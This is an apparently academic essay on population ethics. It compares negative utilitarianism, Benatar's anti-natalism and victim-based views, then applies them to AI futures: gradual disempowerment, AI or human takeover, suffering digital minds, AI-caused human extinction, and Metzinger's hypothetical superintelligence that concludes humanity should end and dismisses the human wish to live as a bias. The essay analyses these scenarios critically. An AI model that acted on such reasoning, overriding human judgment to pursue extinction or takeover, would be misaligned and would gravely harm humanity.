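The harm-minimisation view is based on whether each person could have done better, while negative utilitarianism adds up suffering regardless of whether anything makes up for it. In Subordinate, A's 3 points of happiness exceed her 1 point of suffering, so the harm-minimisation view permits Subordinate when Empty is the only alternative. Negative utilitarians still prefer Empty because it avoids the 3 points of suffering in Subordinate.

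If we add Free as an option, the harm-minimisation view now forbids Subordinate, because its people could have had better lives. Negative utilitarians still rank Subordinate above Free by 3 points, because they don't count the lost happiness. A victim-based theorist can therefore object to a comfortable life under machines because it deprives people of something better, while a negative utilitarian can object to the deprivation only if it causes suffering.

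Threshold views can also permit an outcome that the harm-minimisation view rules out. Suppose C's level in Mixed were −0.1 instead of −5. The harm-minimisation view would still require us to choose Empty, because C would be worse off in Mixed than she could have been. On a threshold view, which depends on how deeply C suffers, her life wouldn't be nearly bad enough to prevent A's and B's happiness from making up for it.

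### Smart's weapon

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from R. N. Smart's short note *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), in which a ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everybody alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart considered this conclusion wicked. He added that on this theory painless killing would be a "benefit to the victim", and that mourning her out of sympathy would be irrational.

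Victim-based theories and suffering-focused views reach opposite verdicts about the victim. Suppose an existing person would have a lifetime welfare of 10 if she lived out her life, and a painless early death would reduce it to 4 by removing 7 of her 12 points of happiness and 1 of her 2 points of suffering.

| Option | Existing person's welfare | Total suffering | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless killing, with no successors | 4 | 1 | 6 |
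| Empty | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Free | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Negative utilitarians rank the killing first, but the harm-minimisation view forbids it, alone among the three options, because she loses 6 points that she could have had. With eight billion people like her, the killing causes 48 billion points of harm. Fehige's view can also count against the killing, since most people want to go on living, and frustrating that desire is worse than satisfying it.

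The harm-minimisation view doesn't always rule out killing her, though. If Captive were the only alternative, the captives' harm of 15 would exceed her loss of 6, and the view would require the killing. So would the total view, since the killing has a total of 4 and Captive has −5. Mostly good futures are a bigger problem for the harm-minimisation view. Suppose that in Thomas's future with 10²⁰ people, one person in 100,000 has a life at −5. The total harm is 5 × 10¹⁵, about a hundred thousand times the harm of killing everyone now alive. If those were the only two options, the view would require the killing, even though almost everyone in the long future would flourish.

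This follows only if nobody can end humanity peacefully, because a generation that stopped having children would cause no harm. It is still a serious objection to the view as a complete guide to action. Horton's theory avoids it in the mostly good future, where the miserable minority can't object because total welfare would be far lower if everyone now alive were killed. Anyone who thinks we may never kill innocent people for such reasons has to add rights to the harm-minimisation view, under which only losses count.

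### Are the rival theories any safer?

Knutsson calls Smart's objection the world destruction argument, and he thinks it gives utilitarians no reason to prefer their traditional theory to the negative one. He doesn't dispute that negative utilitarianism can imply that killing everyone would be right, but he argues that traditional utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, face arguments that are at least as strong.

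Traditional utilitarianism also favours painless extinction if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. It would favour killing us all and replacing us with slightly happier beings, even if we already lived in a paradise without suffering. In the earlier case, an AI system kills the existing person at 4 and raises A, B and C at 8. The total view ranks this above Empty by 28 to 10, but negative utilitarianism forbids it because total suffering would rise from 2 to 7.

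Some traditional utilitarians find replacement attractive. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that if we could create beings with far better lives than ours, we should step aside for them. He imagines a sky in which every light is a "blissful robot". Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö hasn't defended killing anyone to bring this about.

Knutsson thinks killing people to prevent terrible suffering is less objectionable than killing them to create more happiness. He compares the first kind of killing to putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. These examples don't show very much, because the animal is better off dead and the would-be murderer is a threat to others, and neither is true of most of the people Smart's ruler would kill.

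Knutsson also considers the reply that a good utilitarian would develop a character that made her unable to kill everyone. He rejects it as a defence of either theory because it concedes that the killing might still be right. I find this persuasive, but it leaves both theories open to the same objection. His comparison is for people already drawn to utilitarianism, and a reader who believes in a right not to be killed can reject both theories.

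### Human extinction doesn't end suffering

Mogensen points out that Smart's argument, as stated, isn't valid, because other animals would go on suffering. For negative utilitarians, it works only if the weapon destroys every creature that can suffer. Empty's advantage over Free in the table has the same problem. It comes from avoiding 6 points of human suffering, and changes in the lives of animals could easily cancel that.

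Knutsson lists several ways human extinction might increase suffering. Wild animals might take over the land people now use, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died out, creatures that can suffer might evolve again. He also thinks that if AI systems wiped us out, they could create far more sentient beings than there are now. But if humanity survives, it could spread suffering beyond Earth. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

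Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing the theory on needs instead of suffering.

### What suffering-focused writers recommend

Writers who accept a suffering-focused ethics and think about the long-term future generally recommend making bad futures less likely or less bad, especially those with suffering on an enormous scale ("s-risks"), rather than trying to bring about extinction. One reason is that people with other ethical views can support this work. Turning Captive into Free lowers total suffering from 17 to 8 and raises total welfare from −5 to 34, so negative and traditional utilitarians both approve. They would disagree about trying to replace Free with Empty.

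They also reject violence, for several reasons. It would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and provoke opposition. A failed attempt to end humanity could leave a damaged world with more suffering in it. And anyone who thinks her moral theory might be wrong should hesitate to do something that nearly every other theory condemns.

Knutsson adds that negative utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise with people who have other values. He suggests that they should even promote other people's happiness when this requires little sacrifice, partly because happier people tend to suffer less. He also describes an argument that if the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do, and our own choice is evidence about theirs. Someone who destroys what others value should therefore expect more of those agents to destroy what she values.

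*Pessimism about the Future* considers an asteroid that would wipe out all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. It argues that letting the asteroid hit would not be unreasonable, even for someone who thinks we have special duties to those close to us. The paper does not recommend this, but its example avoids most of the practical objections, since nobody has to attack anyone and no animals are left to suffer.

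The asteroid would still kill billions of people who could have gone on living good lives. On the harm-minimisation view, that loss counts against letting it hit, although enough future misery could outweigh it, as with the killing. A pure negative utilitarian can count only the suffering the asteroid would cause or prevent, so her case for deflecting it, like her case against violence, depends on how much suffering would follow. People who merely give suffering extra weight have another reason to deflect it, because they can also count the happiness that would be lost. They can also accept a duty to save lives, since they don't have to believe that only suffering matters.

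## Does the ranking lead to anti-natalism?

Anti-natalists hold that it is wrong to bring people into existence, or that doing so always harms them. David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist philosopher, ranks Empty above Captive, but also above Free if anyone in Free feels any pain. He asks whether each person would have been better off never existing, whereas a negative utilitarian adds up suffering across people. Victim-based theorists ask Benatar's question on behalf of the captives, so if his answer is right, everyone in Free who feels any pain has a complaint too.

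### Benatar's four claims

Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. His main argument compares a world in which someone exists with a world in which she never does. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to his critics, restates it as four claims:

1. Pain is bad for the person who feels it.
2. Pleasure is good for the person who feels it.
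3. When pain is absent, that is good, even if nobody is there to benefit.
4. When pleasure is absent, that isn't bad, unless somebody is deprived of it.

Pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind. By the last two claims, Benatar means that absent pain is better than the pain the person would have suffered, and that absent pleasure is no worse than the pleasure she would have had.

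Suppose, as in the comparison with negative utilitarianism, that A's life in Free contains 10 points of happiness and 2 of suffering.

| | A exists in Free | A never exists | Which has the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 2 | None | Never existing |
| Happiness | 10 | None | Neither |

Never existing has an advantage for A and no disadvantage, so Benatar concludes that it is better for her. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objected that we need to know how good the pleasures are and how bad the pains are. Benatar replied that the quantities don't matter, because only one option has an advantage. He says that even "a single pin prick" would make it better never to have started an otherwise perfect life. The only exception is a life without any pain, and he thinks nobody has ever had one.

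His verdict is therefore much stronger than the Asymmetry, under which A's life at 8 is neutral. He also argues separately that most lives are far worse than the people living them believe, but the argument from the four claims doesn't depend on this and applies to lives that are good overall.

Benatar accepts that, on his view, it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out, although the last generation would bear heavy burdens. He allows that other people's interests can sometimes outweigh the reason against having a child, but he thinks the child's own interests never count in favour of creating her.

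### Starting lives and ending them

Benatar thinks never existing is better than living, but he denies that this makes dying better than continuing to live. He argues that people who exist usually have an interest in continuing to exist, while nobody has an interest in coming into existence. He therefore thinks a life must be much worse before it stops being worth continuing than before it stops being worth starting. He compares this to a film that you wouldn't have chosen to see but may as well finish once you are halfway through. Benatar would prefer a world in which humanity had peacefully died out, but he would still condemn Smart's ruler, who destroys humanity painlessly.

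McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that Benatar can't consistently hold this combination of views, and that his premises imply that death is preferable to continued life. The four claims don't seem to imply this. Claim 4 makes an exception for people who can be deprived of pleasure, and death deprives a person who already exists. His separate argument about the poor quality of life is more vulnerable to their objection. If our remaining years would be mostly bad, death deprives us of little good, and only our wish to live counts against it. Still, most people think that killing someone against her will is wrong even if her future would have been bleak, and Benatar can agree.

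Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, raises a different problem. Suppose you are 39 and will have a toothache next year. That gives nobody a reason to want you dead, or to regret that you were born. Belshaw asks why the same toothache should have been a reason against creating you. He thinks that setting different thresholds for starting and continuing a life doesn't explain this. We may finish a film that we wouldn't have queued for, but only because queuing takes time and effort, since the film is equally good either way. Different thresholds also usually matter only in borderline cases. An employer might keep a mediocre worker whom she wouldn't hire today, but Benatar needs most lives to be worth continuing even though almost none were worth starting.

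### A painless life and a better one

Mogensen argues that Benatar's own commitments count against his conclusion. He imagines a possible person, Davina, who could live through two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Davina never exists | – | – |
| Painless life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar's argument implies that never existing is better for Davina than the mixed life, because the mixed life contains some suffering. But he also considers a life without suffering, and writes that "we should be indifferent between such an existence and never existing". Mogensen's argument then runs as follows.

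1. Never existing isn't better for Davina than the painless life. Benatar says so himself.
2. The mixed life is better for her than the painless one. She loses 2 points in the second period but gains 4 in the first.
3. If never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the painless life, which contradicts step 1.
4. So never existing isn't better for her than the mixed life.

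The argument also works for Free. A's life there, with 10 points of happiness and 2 of suffering, is plausibly better for her than a painless life with 1 point of happiness. Never existing isn't better than that painless life, so it isn't better than her life in Free.

According to Mogensen, Benatar relies on the decomposition principle, the principle that a bad change plus a neutral change is always a bad change. The pain in Davina's mixed life is a disadvantage and the pleasure isn't an advantage, but it doesn't follow that the life as a whole is worse than never existing.

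Someone defending Benatar could deny step 2 and say that no amount of pleasure makes up for pain within a life. That would be a drastic claim, since people accept pain for the sake of later pleasure, as in Belshaw's example of paying for painful dental work in order to enjoy ice cream again. Denying step 2 also fits badly with claim 4, under which the pleasure that an existing person misses is a real loss.

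Denying step 1 is no better. If never existing were better than a painless life, the reason couldn't be that it avoids pain, and the four claims give no other reason.

Benatar's reply to Metz suggests a third way out. He wrote that it makes no sense to judge the missing pleasures of someone who never exists by the standards we apply to people who do. A defender could say that extra pleasure counts when we compare two lives Davina might have, but not when we compare a life with no life. We then couldn't chain the comparisons. Never existing would be better than the mixed life, the mixed life would be better than the painless one, and the painless one would be no worse than never existing. Thomas accepts patterns like this, but only for claims about what we ought to choose. But Benatar claims that never existing is *better* for her, and few philosophers will accept that betterness can follow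 this pattern.

His word "indifferent" raises a further problem. If he means the painless life and never existing are exactly equal in value for Davina, then the mixed life, which is better than the painless one, is also better than never existing, and creating her would be a benefit. To avoid this, he would have to say that the painless life and never existing are incommensurate, as defenders of the Asymmetry say about adding good lives to a population.

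### Is the fourth claim true?

Other critics focus on the four claims. Ben Bradley, in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, objected that it is incoherent to call the presence of pleasure "good" and its absence merely "not bad" and then deny that the presence is better. Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, thinks a comparative reading avoids this objection but reveals a different mistake. If we judge never existing by the standards of someone who exists, A would have avoided 2 points of suffering but also missed 10 points of happiness. If we instead suppose that A never exists, nothing is good or bad for her, so she neither avoids suffering nor misses happiness. Piller argues that Benatar evaluates the absence of pain in the first way and the absence of pleasure in the second.

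If we could count the pains a person avoids by never existing and ignore the pleasures she misses, we could also count the pleasures and ignore the pains, because nobody would be there to avoid them. Then every life with any pleasure in it would benefit the person who has it, and even a captive who once enjoyed a meal would have been lucky to be born. Piller rejects both arguments for the same reason.

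Benatar has an answer. He grants that we could say, without contradiction, that absent pleasure is bad for someone who never exists. He thinks we shouldn't say it, because we would then be unable to explain four judgments that most of us accept:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits she will receive, but not strange to avoid having one because she would suffer.
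- We can regret creating a miserable child for her sake, but we can't regret, for her sake, having failed to create a happy one.
- We are rightly sad about people suffering far away, but we needn't mourn the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

The first of these is the Asymmetry, stated as a claim about duties. So Benatar is arguing that anyone who accepts the Asymmetry should accept his explanation of it, and with it his anti-natalism.

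The philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who wrote that Benatar's conclusion is "probably right" but that she hadn't found an argument for it, offered a simpler explanation of the Asymmetry. She says our obligations are to people who do or will exist. Creating a miserable child sets back somebody's interests, while not creating a happy child sets back nobody's. Benatar replies that Weinberg looks only at what happens when we break each duty. If we keep a duty to create a happy child, there is somebody whose interests we have advanced, but if we keep a duty not to create a miserable child, there is nobody. These cases would lead us to expect the reverse of the Asymmetry. A theorist who requires a complainant can answer that breaking a duty to people means wronging somebody, so we should look at the cases in which we break it. But she has to assume this, because Benatar's challenge shows that it doesn't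 follow merely from the fact that interests depend on existence.

Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, accepts the four claims but denies that they lead to anti-natalism. The claims are supposed to explain judgments about whole lives, happy or miserable, but Benatar applies the claims to parts of lives, such as single pains and pleasures. The result depends on when we assess the life as a whole.

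If we first compare each pain and pleasure with its absence, and only then assess the life, every life containing pain comes out as a harm. It would follow that we have a duty not to create happy people, and that we should be relieved, for the child's sake, whenever a happy child isn't born. Most of us don't make those judgments, so the four claims, applied this way, don't explain the judgments we do make.

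If we first decide whether a life is happy or miserable overall, and then apply the four claims to the whole life, all four judgments follow. A miserable life is bad and its absence is good, while a happy life is good and its absence isn't bad. But the claims no longer imply that a happy life harms the person who has it.

So Benatar's evidence supports only the version of his claims that doesn't lead to his conclusion. Yoshizawa suggests Benatar could reply that ordinary judgments are imprecise and that his claims explain the rough thinking behind them. That might be enough if there were no other good explanation, but applying the same claims to whole lives explains the judgments at least as well. Yoshizawa's objection seems to me the most damaging of these, because it grants Benatar nearly everything he asks for. It also shows why the welfare levels in the five futures don't lead to anti-natalism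 on their own, since A's 8 in Free, for example, already takes her suffering into account.

### Harm without consent

An anti-natalist could abandon the four claims and object to the act of creating someone. Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) starts with a hypothetical case. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but can't land there, so he drops bars of gold from a plane. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, because the gold is worth millions, but nobody asked him, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him.

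Shiffrin distinguishes preventing a greater harm from conferring a pure benefit, which is a good that doesn't rescue anyone from harm. We may injure someone without her consent to prevent a greater harm, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious person's arm while saving her life, but ordinarily not to confer a pure benefit. A child is in no danger before she exists, so her parents expose her to the harms of life, without her consent, for the sake of pure benefits.

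Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally problematic and may leave parents owing something to their children, but she stops short of anti-natalism because she doesn't think it is always wrong. Her argument challenges the reply that A's life in Free is good overall, since the islander is also better off overall. A defender of having children therefore needs to point to a difference between the cases. The most obvious is that the islander already had a body, an unbroken arm and the right to be left alone. A has none of these before she exists, and her parents can't leave her as she was.

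Shiffrin's argument concerns what parents may do to a child, so even if she is right, it doesn't show that Empty is the better outcome. It gives us no reason to be glad if people become infertile through nobody's choice.

Weinberg's book *The Risk of a Lifetime* treats having a child as imposing a risk. Her test is roughly whether it would be rational for you to accept the same risk as a condition of your own birth, in exchange for being allowed to have children at that risk. She also requires that parents want to raise and love the child. This is far more permissive than minimising expected harm. Parents who expected a future like Free could pass her test, but parents who thought their child would probably end up in Captive could not, so on this approach the case against having children depends on the circumstances.

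### Is the Asymmetry unstable?

Belshaw shares Benatar's conclusion but rejects his argument. He also rejects the Asymmetry's middle position, on which creating a happy person is permitted but not required. He argues that nearly every good life has bad parts, and each bad part seems to be a reason against starting the life. If the good parts are reasons in favour, they will sometimes outweigh the bad parts, and we will be required to create someone. If they aren't, nothing can outweigh the bad parts, and creating anyone is forbidden.

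The standard answer, from McMahan, is that the good parts of a life can cancel the bad ones without giving us a reason to start it. Belshaw objects that the bad parts are still there. If we could remove a future child's migraines without changing anything else, we would have a reason to do it, so her happiness can't have made the migraines irrelevant.

Belshaw thinks we should talk about compensation instead. An adult can accept a painful operation because she wants the years it will give her. A newborn can't want future years, so later pleasures can't compensate the baby for present pain. Since every human life begins with some uncompensated pain, and future pleasure is no reason to start a life, it is wrong to start one, at least if we consider only the child. On this view, a headache at 45 doesn't count against creating someone, but an infant's colic does. If people came into existence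 as adults, Belshaw would have no objection to creating them.

He accepts that his argument also implies that, if we consider only the baby, we should end its life painlessly once it has begun. He adds that the interests of parents and others often justify having and raising children. Benatar, criticising an earlier version of the argument, thought its premises far more controversial than his own.

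McMahan replied to Belshaw in the same issue. He finds the conclusion about babies so implausible that only a very convincing argument could support it, and he doesn't think parents' wishes could justify repeatedly inflicting uncompensated suffering on an innocent infant. He also denies that infants' pains go uncompensated. He thinks an infant has a weak interest in its near future, because the same stream of consciousness continues, so a pleasure an hour later can make up for an earlier pain.

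Another of his objections concerns a couple whose child, if they conceive now, will have almost no sense of smell. If the woman takes medicine for six weeks first, they will have a different child who can enjoy food properly. Most of us think they should wait. On Belshaw's view they have no reason to, because the only difference is some extra pleasure for a child who doesn't yet exist.

McMahan prefers a weaker asymmetry. He thinks our reason not to cause suffering is almost as strong when the sufferer would otherwise never exist as when she would exist anyway, but our reason to confer benefits is much weaker when the beneficiary would otherwise never exist. On this view, having a child is generally permissible because the good in most lives exceeds the bad by enough to make up for this difference.

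He admits that the view has costs, including a possible version of the Sadistic Conclusion. This might arise if, for example, each point of suffering counts four times. A captive, with no happiness and 5 points of suffering, scores −20. A person in Subordinate, with 3 points of happiness and 1 of suffering, scores −1. It would then be worse to create 21 people in Subordinate, whose lives are worth living, than to create one captive. McMahan thinks there may be a way to avoid this result.

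His reply answers Belshaw's anti-natalism without defending the Asymmetry. He agrees that we have some reason to create happy people, so he also rejects the middle position, but in the opposite direction from Belshaw. Someone who wants to keep the middle position can question whether the bad parts of a life count separately. On the harm-minimisation view, a child has a complaint about her migraines if she could have lived without them. She has no complaint about existing if her life is worth living and no better one was available. This explains why we should remove the migraines if we can, and why they don't make it wrong to create her if we can't. It doesn't explain why her happiness can offset the migraines but never gives us a reason to create her, so McMahan's old worry that the distinction is ad hoc remains.

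Roberts blocks the step to anti-natalism in a similar way. She considers the third child she never had, and supposes that the child would have been as well off as possible and that nobody else would have been worse off. An anti-natalist has to say that having this child would have made things worse, which Roberts finds highly implausible. She thinks a good life is better for the child than never existing, and no available life would have been better still. Nobody in the world with the child therefore bears a loss, so by her existence condition that world can't be the worse one.

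Benatar would say that the child bears one as soon as she feels any pain. Roberts's condition therefore refutes him only if we also accept her judgment that a good life, pains included, is better for the child than no life. It protects only futures in which everyone is well off. A realistic long future would contain some miserable people, and Roberts agrees with Benatar that the empty world ranks above it, though she still thinks we are permitted to create its people.

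### A machine that recommends extinction

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent AI that reaches the anti-natalist conclusion out of compassion. He stipulates that the AI respects human interests and the values we gave it, and that people recognise it as a better moral reasoner than themselves.

The system finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and that almost none have a positive or even neutral balance of joy and suffering over their lives. It notices that people think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier, and infers that they implicitly value minimising suffering above maximising joy. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Humans can't accept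 this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing.

Metzinger stresses that he isn't predicting this scenario, and he doesn't estimate its probability. He wants to show that a machine that was a superior moral agent could conceivably arrive at anti-natalism without malfunctioning. By anti-natalism he means a peaceful end to humanity, and he notes that anti-natalists generally don't favour killing anyone. He imagines the machine gently trying to persuade us, and expects humans would declare war on it.

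The ranking depends largely on the assumption about welfare. If almost every life has welfare below zero, the people in Free, like those in Captive, would be better off never existing, and Empty would rank first even on the total view. The machine wouldn't need to be an anti-natalist in Benatar's sense to reach this ranking, because nearly everyone agrees that we shouldn't create people whose lives are bad overall.

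Metzinger grants that this premise might be false, or that we could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or the machine itself might change our brains until our lives had a positive balance, which he calls "Scenario 2". The machine's choice would then depend much more on its values. If it aimed only to minimise suffering, it would still prefer Empty to a future with any suffering in it. If it gave suffering extra weight but also counted happiness, it might not prefer Empty. Metzinger leaves open which kind of priority it would adopt.

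Metzinger also assumes that the machine would have authority on ethical questions. He doesn't believe in moral facts that it could discover, so its task is to make our existing values consistent. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that there is no uniquely correct way to do this. If the machine inferred our values from our behaviour, it would never conclude that our wish to live is a bias. If it worked out what we would want with better information and more consistent principles, its creators would have to choose the rules for resolving our inconsistencies. Gloor has some sympathy for the idea of an existence bias, but he asks why, if the machine couldn't persuade us by argument, we should trust its creators' definition of ethics over our own view of which outcomes are unacceptable.

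Benatar opposes killing mainly because people who exist have an interest in continuing to exist. A machine that discounted this interest as an evolved bias would need another reason not to kill people whose lives it judged to be bad, such as a right to life that doesn't depend on whether they are correct to want to live.

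## Which AI futures does the ranking apply to, and what would it change?

Almost every theory discussed so far ranks Empty above Captive, so how much that ranking matters in practice depends on how closely real AI futures resemble those two. Writers on AI risk mostly describe who would hold power and pay less attention to how well people would live, which is what the ranking depends on.

### Losing influence gradually

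*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that taxes AI profits and runs an automated police force has less reason to care what its citizens want. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue.

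In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep a comfortable income from investments or state payments, while almost all economic activity serves machines. Quality of life needn't fall below today's. This resembles Subordinate, but new people might have a welfare level of 8 instead of 2, depending on how much powerlessness lowers welfare. At 8, this future is as good as Free on a theory that counts only welfare. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

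In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't meet their basic needs. People live like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". But because cognitive work would be cheap, the same people might have endless entertainment and drugs that keep them in pleasant states. Someone who measures welfare by pleasure might rate those lives highly, while someone who cares about autonomy or achievement might rate them near zero.

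This argument makes Captive less likely in one respect. People lose power because machines do their work better, so a machine economy would have little use for forced human labour. Neglect seems more likely. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the path that starts with AI displacing workers ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. Captivity would need some other motive, such as a ruler who enjoys domination. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that a machine-run culture might use people as a resource in ideological battles they barely understand.

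If captivity did begin, it could last. In the past, a regime that failed to support its people eventually collapsed because it depended on them. AI would remove that dependence. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. If unemployment and unrest disrupted the AI industry, the process might stall while people still had some influence.

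### Rulers and digital minds

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) points out that society under a permanent world dictator could be anywhere from the best possible to the worst possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. So knowing that a future is a lasting dictatorship isn't enough to tell which of our examples it matches.

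Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks a human dictator could plausibly be worse than an AI one. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, and mentions that current models are patient and honest. He calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in it. Good behaviour in a system that obeys its makers is weak evidence of how a system that has overthrown them would behave. But people who seize absolute power are probably worse than a randomly chosen person, which supports his view.

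Victim-based theorists need to know how many people would live below zero, and a ruler's moral standards are only indirect evidence of that. Forethought mentions an AI that takes over and conserves humans the way we conserve giant pandas. If the reserve were comfortable, nobody in it would have a life below zero, even if the AI were indifferent to human values. A cruel human dictator who wanted many subjects could create a future much closer to Captive.

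If AI systems can suffer, a future with large numbers of miserable digital workers is also Captive, even if no human is mistreated. If humans live well alongside them, it is closer to Mixed. Suppose we add digital workers at −5 each to Free, where A, B and C total 24. With four workers, the new total is 4. With five, it is −1, so even the total view ranks Empty above this future. Digital minds are easy to copy, so miserable minds could soon outnumber happy ones. Forethought lists the treatment and legal rights of digital beings among the decisions that could become permanent.

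### When AI kills everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They sort these by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems, or nobody. In the scenario where nobody intends it, robots gain legal rights and take over nearly all work. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve while the machine economy continues.

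On the wider reading, which includes all sentient beings, whether that world is empty depends on whether the robots are sentient, which the people in the scenario argue about before they die. Many of the robots claim to be sentient, but often because people have trained or asked them to. If the robots feel nothing, only animals are left. If the robots have a welfare level of 8, the outcome is like the earlier case in which an AI system kills the existing person and raises A, B and C. If their welfare level is −5, everybody alive today has died and the world is still Captive.

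In another scenario, a robotics company releases pathogens that target humans and leave most other animals alive. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they think preventing sudden killings is arguably more urgent. But only the kind of extinction they leave out matches Empty, where everyone alive lives out their life in comfort.

| AI outcome | Closest example | What the classification depends on |
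|---|---|---|
| People keep their incomes but lose their influence | Subordinate | How much powerlessness lowers welfare |
| Many people can't meet basic needs | Mixed or Captive, or extinction | How many are miserable, and whether they survive |
| A dictator or small group rules permanently | Any of the populated futures | What the rulers want |
| Digital minds suffer in large numbers | Captive, or Mixed if others live well | Whether AI systems can suffer |
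| AI kills everyone and sentient machines remain | None of the five | How well the machines live |

These sources don't give the figures we would need to rank the outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" and describe living conditions, but give no numbers for either. Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as possibilities. Davidson compares how good two kinds of takeover would be, not how likely they are.

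Every victim-based theory counts the deaths themselves, because the people killed exist whatever we do. As with Smart's weapon, each person killed loses 6 points, which comes to 48 billion for everyone now alive. Suppose a quiet end to humanity isn't possible, and the only alternative to the killing is a future in which existing people keep their 10 points. On the harm-minimisation view, the killing then involves less harm only if more than 9.6 billion future people would live at −5.

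At ten billion births a century, Captive passes that number in about a hundred years, and a future in which half of all people are miserable passes it in about two hundred. A future in which one person in 100,000 is miserable, as in Holtug's example, takes nearly ten million years. Captive is also worse for the existing person than our example assumes, since a takeover that enslaved her descendants would probably enslave her as well. If it lowered her welfare from 10 to 2, being killed, which leaves her at 4, would be better for her too.

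### Very long lives for people already alive

These sums assume that existing people have only an ordinary lifespan to lose, but people alive today might live into the far future. Even a 1% chance of a million-year life would add 10,000 expected years for each person, compared with the 40 or so she can otherwise expect. Some person-affecting theorists count only people who will exist whatever we do, and they often conclude that the far future hardly matters, because almost anything we do changes who will be born. Yet on these views, a small chance of very long or very good lives for people alive today could matter more than everything else combined.

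Two other possibilities would increase the number of people who count. If computers could run copies of a living person's mind, and each copy counted as that person rather than as a new person, a vast future population could consist of people who already exist. Distant aliens may also exist already, and our descendants could help or harm them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what people now alive should want if they consider only their own interests. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 more years on average, and that superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone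 immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, giving people 60 in total, the limit is 33%.

Most people value an extra decade of life less when they already expect to live for centuries. Bostrom allows for this with a formula from health economics, which lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. He then assumes that the risk falls over time as researchers make the technology safer. Because people die in the meantime, the best delay is between a few months and a few years under many of the assumptions he tries. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system.

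Bostrom doesn't endorse any particular policy, and he notes that existing people may also care about future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The sum comes out the same if superintelligence is certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. Launching it gives those 100 people 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 otherwise. Launching is also better on the harm-minimisation view, because it deprives the 97 people of 3,880 years, while not launching deprives the other three of 4,080. Anyone who finds this appalling has to appeal to a right not to be killed, as in the case of Smart's weapon.

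Bostrom's simple model also assumes that everybody dies if things go wrong. If the machines instead keep everybody alive for 1,400 miserable years, and a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 49%. If a year of misery is ten times as bad, the limit is about 9%. Life extension therefore gives existing people more to lose from captivity as well as from death.

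The model also leaves out A, B and C. Bostrom's person-affecting perspective covers only people alive now, so it ranks Captive and Free equally when the existing person has 10 in both. Victim-based theories count the captives, but their rankings also change if people could live much longer. If the existing person's remaining 40 years are worth 6 points, 1,400 equally good years are worth 210. If she could have had those years, killing her deprives her of 210 points instead of 6. With eight billion people like her, it would take about 336 billion captives to outweigh killing them all, or more than 3,300 years of Captive at ten billion births a century.

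Empty may no longer be free of harm either. If existing people could get these long lives only by taking the risks that lead to populated futures, each of them loses 204 points in an Empty where they die at the usual age. If the machines in Empty can also extend lives, existing people lose nothing.

### Preventing extinction or improving survival

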